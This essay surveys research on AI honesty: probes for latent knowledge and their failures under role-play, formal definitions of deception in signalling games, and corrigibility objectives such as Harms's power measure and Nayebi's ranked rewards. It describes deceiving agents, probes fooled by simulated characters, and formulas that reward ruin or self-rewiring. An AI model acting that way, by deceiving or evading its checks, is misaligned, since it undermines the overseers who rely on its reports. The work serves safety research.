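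Because real data rarely contains anything so artificial, the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then stated that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similar pattern once the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

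Each text in a pair contains Alice's verdict and ends with a verdict of its own. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may detect only whether these two words match, which is a simpler explanation than that it reports Alice's beliefs, because matching the words requires no representation of Alice.

In the third experiment, the prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the test question. The task was to pick the topic of a short text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the examples described her as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the 50 contrast-consistent probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on these texts but did well on all other topics. Principal component analysis and k-means mostly gave the right answer, and so did the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL.

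The third experiment is the closest to the human simulator, because the probe had to match what Alice would say about a text she had not yet discussed. It also provides the weakest evidence, because the effect appeared clearly with only one method on one model.

The consistency loss may not explain why the original method, contrast-consistent search, worked. Principal component analysis does not optimize for consistency, yet its answers agreed with those of contrast-consistent search more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would predict. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) nevertheless keeps the older interpretation of the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of the truth.

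### Removing the distraction

Both texts in a pair end with the same random word, such as "Banana", so the word alone cannot give one text a high score and the other a low one. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the random words still mattered because models also represent combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Such a combination differs between the two texts, and subtracting one average for the whole dataset does not remove it.

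Their repair first averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. This cancels whatever distinguishes "yes" from "no", including truth, and leaves what the texts have in common. An algorithm then sorts the pairs into clusters by these averages, which puts the "Banana" prompts and the "Shed" prompts in different clusters. Finally, the researchers subtract a separate average within each cluster and train the probe as before. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B:

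| | Contrast-consistent search | With clustering | Probe trained with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion stated | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Tricky claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Tricky claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Clustering removes most of the damage from the random words and from Alice's stated opinion. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment with her implied opinion. On three other models, the probes gave accurate answers with or without clustering, which is another reason not to rely much on that result.

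The last two rows show an effect that clustering does not remove. The "Professor Smith" prompt attributes the answers to an invented professor, a careful expert who avoids common myths. Adding it raised accuracy by about ten points, which would not happen if the probe read a fixed store of knowledge. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

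More consistency conditions are unlikely to help, because a well-informed character's beliefs also satisfy any logical rule that knowledge satisfies. Burns suggested in 2022 that only a few features would behave like truth, so people could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

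### Four conditions for belief

If consistency is too weak, one can ask what else an internal state must do to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy. The state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence. It respects logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change it.
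- Uniformity. The same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use. The model relies on it, in a role appropriate to belief, when producing its output.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no single condition is enough. An earlier probe by Azaria and Mitchell, trained for accuracy alone, classified common facts with over 80% accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Contrast-consistent search relies on a form of coherence, which other properties also satisfy. One of their examples is whether most Westerners believe a sentence.

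The four conditions exclude most of the trivial cases so far. The "Banana" feature is not accurate, and neither is Alice's opinion about companies. But Herrmann and Levinstein include no separate condition for simulated characters, and the beliefs of a well-informed character satisfy the four conditions much better. Educated people's beliefs are accurate on settled questions, the only ones researchers can use to test accuracy. They are also fairly coherent and cover every subject.

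Researchers test the remaining condition, use, by altering the internal state and observing the output. This could expose the human simulator in the diamond example. Altering the predictor's record of where the diamond is should change its forecast of what an untouched camera will show, while altering its record of what viewers will believe should not. The test is less helpful for a language model, which learned to predict what people write. People write what they believe, so using a record of human opinion would also help the model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that no comprehensive test for use exists yet, because nobody understands well enough how these models produce their output.

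### Truth probes and role-play

Much of the later work trains probes on statements that people have labelled true or false. Labels solve the problem in Theorem 1 by singling out one feature. They also bring back the problem Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid, because a probe that detects what the labellers believe fits the labels at least as well as one that detects what the model knows.

Researchers have tested whether such probes' readings change when a model plays a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and used a probe to score falsehoods that these figures would have believed. For Darwin, one such falsehood is that light waves travel through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. The researchers set the scale so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. After they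 trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each figure, it identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the falsehoods' scores rose by only 0.05.

Deeper training had a larger effect. A method that also trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook and on its own self-descriptions raised the score by 0.12. The largest shift, 0.28, was for falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities. It came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. At that point the probe cannot show whether the model has changed its view of the world or is playing a part more thoroughly. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than whether the model believes it.

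von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, obtained less reassuring results. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this form the test has a trivial solution. Every false answer follows instructions to play a character, so a probe that merely recognized those instructions would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers after the same instructions. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed.

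To find out what these probes were detecting, they built three sets of questions on which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood. A scoring rule in the prompt rewards false answers, so the model is more likely to give one.
- A character's belief. The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- Obedience. The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them.

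Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three and separated true from false answers best overall.

This is the most successful repair so far. It excludes the beliefs of the characters in these tests, though partly by definition. von Klinski and colleagues define a model's belief as whatever its default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and they check this by asking each question five times. But the default assistant is also a character that developers train the model to play. If that training taught the assistant to say what people would believe, the human simulator's answers would count as the model's belief. In the diamond example, an assistant that answered "yes" all five times would be honest by this definition, even with a picture covering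 the camera.

The experiments could not have revealed such a case, because von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question the assistant got wrong. They wanted to test whether a probe can recover knowledge that the model has demonstrated. That makes sense for testing a lie detector against role-play, but the human simulator matters on questions where people are mistaken and the model knows better.

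A system may also have no single stable belief to find. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed truth probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. Such a probe would be of little use against a system that has settled on a false answer.

No repair so far excludes simulated beliefs in general. The tests can expose a simulated flat-earther, or a simulated anti-capitalist who avoids the word "company", because researchers know their answers are wrong. The character in Christiano and colleagues' example, an intelligent person watching the camera, is right about everything researchers can check, so the tests would not expose it.

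## Non-deception defined through belief and intention, 2018 to 2026

Definitions of honesty cover what a system states or reports, but people can deceive each other without stating anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, by James Mahon, gives the example of someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, to catch a thief. A system that never speaks meets every definition of truthfulness but may still deceive.

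Mahon starts with a dictionary definition of deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. This is too broad, because it would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as deceiving people. The traditional definition also requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally, and to know or believe that it is false. Philosophers have proposed several changes to this definition, each prompted by an example.

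- Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. So perhaps a deceiver need only lack the belief, without thinking it false.
- Someone keeps another person's false belief alive when it would otherwise have faded.
- Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on Ben's brain. This does not seem to be deception, so perhaps the belief has to rest on evidence that the deceiver supplied.
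- An adult does not correct a child who believes in Santa Claus. Some philosophers count this as deception by omission.

The broadest definition, by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, covers anyone who causes or allows another person to hold a false belief or to go without a true one, whether or not they intend to. Under this definition, a silent system would deceive people whenever it could have corrected them. Mahon notes the objection that keeping people ignorant is different from deceiving them.

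Researchers who build deceptive programs often don't formally define deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports on a review of 18 papers about deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition.

### The war game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that a program can check. They model a game as a causal graph, much like the causal influence diagrams used for shutdown. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

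1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

The definitions of belief and intention here refer only to behaviour, so applying them does not require finding a belief inside the system. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.

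In their war game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. Only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

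The signaller does best by always defending, and the target then does best by attacking only if it sees a retreat. Under the honest alternative, the signaller defends when strong and retreats when weak. The signaller's points are:

| | Strong | Weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest policy | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Always defend, if the target never attacks | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
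| Honest policy, if the target never attacks | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A weak signaller that defends meets all three clauses. It intends the target to hold back, because if the target were going to hold back anyway, the signaller would prefer the honest policy (3.0 against 2.9). The target believes that the signaller is strong, since it holds back and would have attacked if it had observed weakness. This belief is false. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it observed.

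The last step depends on the exact wording. By the behavioural test, the signaller doesn't believe that it is weak either, even though it has observed its weakness, because its type doesn't affect what it does. The traditional definition requires the deceiver to believe that the claim is false, so under that definition there is no deception in the war game. Sahbane and colleagues' example works only with the weaker condition suggested by Michael and the bridge.

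Their clauses can also count innocent people as deceivers, because S has to cause T's decision but need not cause T's false belief. Suppose a shop assistant wants to sell a jacket and truthfully tells a customer that it is waterproof. The customer also wrongly believes that it is wool, and would not have bought it otherwise. All three clauses hold, because the assistant caused the purchase on purpose and does not share the customer's false belief, but the assistant did nothing to suggest that the jacket was wool.

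### Intention as a comparison

The test for intention follows Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They assume that an agent maximizes its expected utility u. Take an action a, a reference set of alternative actions, and a set O of outcomes. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in O if, for some action a′ in the reference set,

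E[u(a)] ≤ E[u(a′), with O fixed as a would make it]

and fixing only some of the outcomes in O would not be enough. In the war game, a is always defending, a′ is the honest policy and O is the target's decision. With the decision fixed, the inequality is 2.9 ≤ 3.0, which is true. Without fixing it, the honest policy is worth only 2.8.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider sets of outcomes because an agent can have more than one sufficient motive. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where two people are having lunch, and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If one were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. A test that fixed one death at a time would therefore imply that Louis intends neither, while fixing both deaths together removes his motive for planting the bomb.

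An action counts as intended only if the agent had at least two actions to choose from. For example, nobody would say an epileptic intended to have a seizure.

The choice of reference set can change which outcomes count as intended. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both results, but if it is another job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the freedom to choose the reference set may seem to invite ad hoc choices. They suggest using a natural default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes adding the action that society considers moral, but they accept that people may disagree about the right model.

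### Misleading systems that do not count as deceptive

Sahbane and colleagues do not discuss the next three cases, which are derivations from their definitions.

A system can come to believe its own falsehood. Suppose a program inspects used cars, recommends those in which it finds no fault, and earns a commission on each sale. During training it lost sales whenever it tested the brakes, so it learned not to test them. It now recommends a car whose brakes are about to fail. By the behavioural test, it believes the brakes are sound, because it recommends the car and would not have if it had observed a fault. The third clause therefore fails, and the program has not deceived the buyer under the definition. The clause rightly keeps honest mistakes from counting as deception, but it also exempts this mistake, which the program makes only because skipping the brake test was profitable. Evans and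 colleagues raised the same worry about honesty in describing strategic delusion.

A system with a fixed policy may intend nothing. A fort with wooden cannons painted to look real always appears well defended, and an attacker who stays away is as badly misled as the target in the war game. But the fort has no alternative action, and Sahbane and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. The deceiver seems to be whoever painted the cannons. That answer is less satisfying if a developer trains an agent to defend always, freezes its policy and wants to certify the result. Sahbane and colleagues' own program would still detect this agent's deception, because it calculates intentions from the payoffs of the game. Outside a game, someone would first have to establish the agent's payoffs.

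The choice of reference policy can also keep an intention from counting as one. Suppose the signaller that always defends is compared with one that defends only when it is weak. Against a target that attacks whenever it sees a retreat, this reference policy misleads every time and earns 0.2 on average. It would earn 2.0 if the target never attacked. Always defending earns 2.9, so the signaller would keep doing it even if the target never attacked. It therefore no longer counts as intending the target to hold back, or as deceiving it, although its behaviour is the same as before.

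### Removing an agent's influence

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of training an agent not to deceive. One method, path-specific objectives, deletes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision during training, so the signaller learns as if it had no influence on the target. In the war game, the only reward that still depends on the signaller's decision is the point it gets for acting in a way that suits its type, so it learns the honest policy.

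The other method, shielding, starts with a reference policy known to be safe. A program calculates the best available policy and checks whether it would deceive the target in any possible situation. If it would not, the agent adopts it, and it becomes the new reference. The result depends heavily on the initial reference policy. By the calculation above, if that policy were the signaller that defends only when weak, shielding would at its first step accept a policy of always defending.

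In a second game, the target bets on the value of X, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Only the signaller sees X, and it sends the target a report. The signaller usually gains when the target bets correctly. But 10% of the time it gains more if the target bets on the next number (0 comes after 2), so its best policy is to report X truthfully except in those cases.

| | War game | Betting game |
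|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Deceptive, best score | Deceptive, best score |
| Influence removed | Honest, best honest score | Not deceptive, learns nothing |
| Shielding | Honest, best honest score | Honest, best honest score |

Removing the influence fails in the betting game because the signaller can gain only by influencing the target. With the arrow deleted, every policy is equally good for the signaller, and the target gets no information about X, so it can only guess and is right a third of the time. With the deceptive signaller it is right 90% of the time, so it would be much better off with an agent that sometimes deceives it. As with the constant encryption machine, nothing requires the recipient to learn anything. Sahbane and colleagues recognize the general problem that an agent without influence will not persuade, teach or coordinate with anyone either.

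Removing the influence also removes only the motive to mislead. If weak signallers liked defending as much as strong ones do, an agent trained this way would always defend, and the target would be misled just as often. This would not be deception under the three clauses, because the agent would defend whether or not the target was going to attack.

Shielding did well in both games, but the tests were small. Each game lasts one step, the target never changes its policy, and the program checks every possible situation, which would be impractical in larger problems. Sahbane and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and note that anyone could find the best policies in these games without training.

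### Signals that mislead

Biologists need a definition that covers animals with no intentions. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed one in 2010, and Fallis and Lewis quote and criticize it in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019). Under Skyrms's definition, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender sends such signals systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

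This definition covers the car program. Worn cars tend to have several faults, so a recommendation is generally evidence against failing brakes. When the brakes are failing, the recommendation moves the buyer's probabilities away from the truth and earns a commission. The painted cannons also count if most visible cannons are real. The definition needs no reference policy, but "benefits" still requires a comparison. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the truth.

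But the war game no longer counts as deception. The target believes the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 both before and after seeing it defend, because every signaller defends. Fallis and Lewis say that a signal sent in every state is uninformative. A system can therefore avoid deception in their sense by giving everyone the same false assurance, as long as its audience has learned to expect this.

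McWhirter's *Deception and Formal Models of Communication* tried to improve on such definitions by also considering the population in which the signals occur. In a version that Fallis and Lewis describe, a sender misuses a signal if receivers who go by its usual meaning would underestimate the probability of the true state and overestimate that of a false one. A signaller that always defends would then be deceptive if all the others were honest, but not if they all behaved the same way it does.

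Skyrms's definition also covers signals that seem innocent. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. The probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the probability of one false location has risen. By Skyrms's definition, seeing the empty cup therefore counts as misleading, although you have only learned something true. For the same reason, a speaker who truthfully rules out one possibility and leaves two open can count as a deceiver.

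The definition can also count accidents as deception. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so the sender benefits in Skyrms's sense. But an uninformative signal would have earned it 12, so the sender may just have made a mistake.

Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate as a whole, and they want the sender's benefit to explain why it sends the signal. This definition no longer counts the empty cup as deceptive, but it also excludes a famous case of animal deception. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Suppose that a male starts with a 10% chance that a mate is nearby, a 5% chance of a predator and an 85% chance of neither. If mates and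 predators both always flash, a flash changes these to 67%, 33% and 0%. When the flash comes from a predator, the probability of the truth has risen from 5% to 33%, so the male is better informed and the signal does not count as misleading.

Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is not deceptive once males' responses have adapted to the predators. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares this position to the question of an executive who asked whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows that "we're lying". *Animal deception and the content of signals*, another paper by Fallis and Lewis, offers a new account of what signals mean, under which the firefly does deceive. It seems hard to classify both the empty cup and the firefly correctly using probabilities alone.

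Fair cooperation can also count as deception. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez analyses a game from Skyrms in which the sender and receiver want somewhat different things, and constructs a compromise between them. Compared with no communication, the compromise raises the sender's average payoff from 4 to 7.33 and the receiver's from 6.67 to 9.33. But one of its signals sometimes lowers the probability of the true state from 33% to 30%, to the sender's advantage. That signal is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard. Martínez is willing to call this deception but denies that either side is manipulating the other, because each signal is only one part of an arrangement that benefits both.

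These games also assume that the sender knows the true state, but AI systems often don't know it. A diagnostic program that reports its best estimate will sometimes tell healthy patients that they are ill, and if its owner earns a fee for every treatment, the owner will profit from these errors. Skyrms's conditions would not distinguish these honest errors from the car program's convenient ones.

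### A functional definition for AI

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, adapt the biological approach to AI. A system sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if

1. the action actually or potentially benefits the system,
2. the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, and
3. the belief differs from the system's own belief, whether or not it is false.

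They say that this avoids attributing intentions to a model. It does still attribute beliefs, and that changes some of the results:

| | Sahbane and colleagues | Fallis and Lewis | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signaller that always defends | Deceptive | Not deceptive, because uninformative | Deceptive, if it believes what it observed |
| Car program that never tests brakes | Not deceptive, because it believes its claim | Deceptive | Not deceptive in a single sale |
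| Fort with painted cannons | Not deceptive, because it has no alternative | Deceptive, if most cannons are real | Unclear, because it has no beliefs |

Chen and colleagues define sustained deception by comparing the receiver's beliefs with the truth rather than with the system's belief, so the car program counts as deceptive over many sales.

An honest system can also meet the three conditions. Suppose a chatbot tells a user, correctly and sincerely, that it cannot diagnose illnesses. The user takes this for modesty and keeps asking for diagnoses, and the extra use improves the chatbot's score on the developer's measures of success. Under the definition, the disclaimer is deceptive because the user's belief differs from the chatbot's, the user acts rationally on that belief, and the chatbot benefits.

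Chen and colleagues offer a partial answer when they distinguish deception from hallucination. They count a false output as strategic if it recurs reliably in similar contexts, influences what the receiver believes and does, and becomes more likely as the benefit increases. A chatbot that gives everyone the same disclaimer would not meet the last condition. But that condition requires behaviour to adapt to its payoff, which is very close to how Sahbane and colleagues define intention. It therefore has the same problem with fixed systems, since painted cannons don't become more numerous when an attack would do more harm.

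### How a constant answerer scores

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines two numerical measures of deception and applies them to 16 language models that had no instruction or evident reason to deceive. A prompt lists which people can contact which others, and asks whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. The correct answer is "Yes" for linked questions, where the chain is complete, and "No" for broken questions, where one link is missing. Reversed versions ask whether the first person *cannot* reach the last.

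The intention score looks for a preference for one conclusion:

ρ = ½ log [ P(Yes | linked) / P(No | broken) × P(No | linked, reversed) / P(Yes | broken, reversed) ]

This score is 0 if the model is equally good at both kinds of question. The behaviour score, δ, measures how often the model contradicts itself. After a broken question, the researchers ask a shorter one about the same missing link. They find how often the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, do the same for the reversed questions, and take the geometric mean of the two rates. They regard neither score as sufficient alone, but treat high values of both as strong evidence of deception.

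The formula for ρ divides by zero if a model always answers "Yes", so the table instead compares a model that answers "Yes" 99% of the time with two other hypothetical models. One almost always answers that a connection exists, however the question is worded. The other answers every short question correctly, but it fails to track long chains and usually answers as if they were complete. The scores are calculated from the formulas, using natural logarithms and assuming that answers are independent.

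| | Long questions right | ρ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "Yes" 99% of the time | 50% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Claims a connection 99% of the time | 50% | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| Assumes a connection in 95% of long chains | 50% | 2.9 | 0.95 |

The first model appears free of deception because Wu and colleagues designed ρ to cancel any preference for a particular word. This correction is sensible, but it lets a model get good scores without reading the question. The second model would count as hallucinating because it never reports the missing link, but a consistent liar would get the same scores. The third model is merely confused by long lists, yet it is the only one that scores high on both measures.

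In the experiments, both scores generally rose as the chains got longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of deception rather than simple error. But models that lose track of long chains and then guess in a preferred direction would produce the same pattern. Another result fits this explanation better. Wu and colleagues told two models that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed, which gave the models a reason to misreport. The intention score moved towards claiming a connection, but the behaviour score, which is meant to detect misreporting, hardly changed.

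## Corrigibility as something to maximize, 2024 to 2026

A system that does nothing deceives hardly anyone and resists no correction, so it does well under most definitions that only forbid certain behavior. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, looked instead for a quantity that a corrigible agent should maximize and on which an idle agent would score zero. In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) argued that obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to shut down all follow from one simple property, corrigibility. He argued that it should be an AI's only goal (CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target"), because an agent with other goals has a reason to protect them from correction.

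### Measuring a person's power

On Harms's account, a corrigible agent increases the power of the person it serves. People have power if their values shape the world through their actions. In Harms's example, Queen Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring the food she orders 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, the average value of her meals is 44.5. If they always bring what she orders, the average is 70. Servants who ignored her orders and read her body language could bring pizza every time, which would raise the average to 80. But Harms counts Alice as powerless then, because her orders make no difference.

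To detect such servants, Harms's formula considers people who hold one set of values but act on another. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, independently from a fixed distribution Q. Write f(v′, v) for the outcome when a person holds v′ but acts on v. If actions reveal exactly which values prompted them, then

power = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))]

where v(…) is how good an outcome is according to v. The response term, on the left of the minus sign, is high if the world does what the action asks for. The baseline term, on the right, is the value of the outcome according to v when the person both holds v′ and acts on it. The servants who read body language respond only to the values Alice holds, so both terms are equal and her power is 0.

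Harms's full measure of corrigibility starts with the power people have with the AI minus the power they would have if it did nothing. Harms multiplies this difference by a score for how similar people's values are in the two cases, to discourage brainwashing. Harms admitted that this score was crude, since it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who might learn from it.

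Harms also found a loophole and closed it by fixing Q in advance and weighting it towards simple values. If Q were instead the actual distribution of people's values, an agent could raise its score by making those values more random. Suppose the agent is obedient and there are two possible sets of values, each favouring a different outcome worth 1. If 90% of people hold the first set, power is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. If the agent changes people's values until the split is even, power rises to 0.5.

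### Ruin on a match

In November 2025 Harms published an example of a much worse flaw. It uses the same two sets of values, equally likely under Q. Under each set, the favoured outcome is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The agent can also ruin the world, which is worth −10 under either set. One possible agent always obeys. Another obeys when a person's action and values differ, and ruins the world when they match.

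| | v and v′ the same | v and v′ different | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey: response term | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always obey: baseline term | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ruin on a match: response term | −10 | 1 | −4.5 |
| Ruin on a match: baseline term | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The obedient agent scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the other agent scores −4.5 + 10 = 5.5. In real use, people act on their own values, so their actions match their values and the higher-scoring agent ruins everything. It obeys only when people's actions don't match their values, which rarely happens outside the formula.

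The ruin never lowers the agent's score. The two terms cancel when v and v′ are the same, and when they differ, the ruin appears only in the baseline term, which is subtracted, so it raises the score. If ruin were worth −1,000, the score would be 500.5. The agent therefore has a reason to make the world as bad as it can, according to as many kinds of values as possible. Harms concluded that it would take over the Earth and might torture people.

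In 2024 Harms argued that maximizing power would lead to obedience. Harms reasoned that the baseline term contains only v′, so the agent could not work very hard against v in that term, and that disobeying would lower the response term. Harms overlooked that an agent can check whether a person's action and values agree.

Hiding people's values from the agent would prevent that check, but the formula would still reward a simpler kind of harm. Suppose the agent can deliver each outcome in a spiteful form, worth 1 to people who want that outcome but −10 to people who want the other. If the agent obeys spitefully, its response term is 1 and its baseline term is (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5, so it also scores 5.5, knowing only what people ask for. In 2024, Harms had noticed this kind of incentive and wrote that it probably needed more thought. The minus sign causes the same problem as in Holtman's car factory,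 where it rewarded an agent for making shutdown look worse.

Harms considered two patches. One drops the baseline term. The other keeps it but draws a third set of values, so that in the baseline the person's action no longer always matches the values they hold. These are the scores that the three formulas give to four agents in the example:

| | Original formula | Baseline dropped | Third set of values |
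|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruin on a match | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| Obey spitefully | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Ignore the person, always deliver the first outcome | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Dropping the baseline removes the reward for ruin and for spite, but an agent that ignores people now gets half marks, and would get more if most of the values in Q favoured the first outcome. Harms similarly objected that if a person's instructions were ambiguous, the agent would serve the most typical values instead, and might gather power until the ambiguity was resolved. Harms objected to the other patch because it is more complicated, keeps the minus sign and does not clearly express what power means. A more concrete problem is that spiteful obedience still scores 5.5 in the table.

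Harms decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale, 17 months after it became public. Harms had found the flaw only while working through a small problem at a reader's request, and remarked that no other researcher who read the work seemed to have noticed it, though few had checked the mathematics. Five months before the flaw became public, Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, had proposed building large AI models whose overriding objective is to empower the people in charge of them.

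Harms still defends the informal version of that aim. One reader, in a review posted under *0. CAST*, suspects that the formula can be repaired. Harms said in an interview recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work on the proposal had followed, so there is little other evidence either way.

### Five ranked rewards

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, divides corrigibility into several quantities and ranks them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* motivates this design with an impossibility result about environments in which an agent can shut itself down for a reward of 0, or rewire itself so that every later reward is a constant more than twice as large as any legitimate one. If legitimate rewards are at most 1 per step, rewiring gives 2.1 per step, and the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, then earning legitimate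 rewards is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and rewiring is worth 21. The agent therefore rewires itself, whatever its designers wanted. It also avoids shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0, and it will accept a catastrophe if a large enough reward follows.

Nayebi's alternative applies to a game with one round. An assistant can act at once, which disables the off switch. It can also propose the action and wait for a person to approve it or turn the assistant off, or it can turn itself off. It may send messages as well. Its reward has five terms:

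- Deference: 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or turning itself off.
- Switch access: minus any change in the probability that the off switch works.
- Truthfulness: 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise.
- Low impact: minus a penalty based on attainable utility preservation.
- Task: the usefulness of the outcome, between −B and B.

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of these terms, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the lower terms can outweigh a failure of deference, truthfulness or low impact. For example, if B is 1 and any impact brings a penalty of at least 0.5, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. The assistant loses 20 points on deference if it acts at once. It could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on low impact and 2 on the task, or 19 in all, so it waits. According to Theorem 1, every optimal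 assistant waits, leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages, has no measured impact and otherwise maximizes the task reward.

This excludes the always-off machine, which loses 20 points by turning itself off. In a workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi called the framework the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". The restriction to the off-switch game matters because that game has no action that rewires rewards, so the weighted sum avoids the impossibility result even though it is still a single number.

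### What the five terms leave open

An assistant that sends no messages gets the full score for truthfulness, because the definition gives 1 point if every message is true, and this holds vacuously when there are none. Nayebi's proof uses this when it improves a lying assistant by replacing each lie with a true sentence or an empty one. Elsewhere Nayebi faults a silent policy for providing no truthful information. That complaint is reasonable, but the formula doesn't support it. For existing language models, Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with tests like TruthfulQA, on which "No comment" always counts as a true answer.

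Once the other terms are at their maximum, an assistant that does speak picks whichever true message leads to the highest task reward, given how the person is likely to respond. If the task reward is a commission on used cars, the best message may say that the brakes are in good condition and omit that the gearbox is failing. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can leave out crucial information and relies on the low-impact term to prevent irreversible actions, but that term does not require the assistant to disclose anything.

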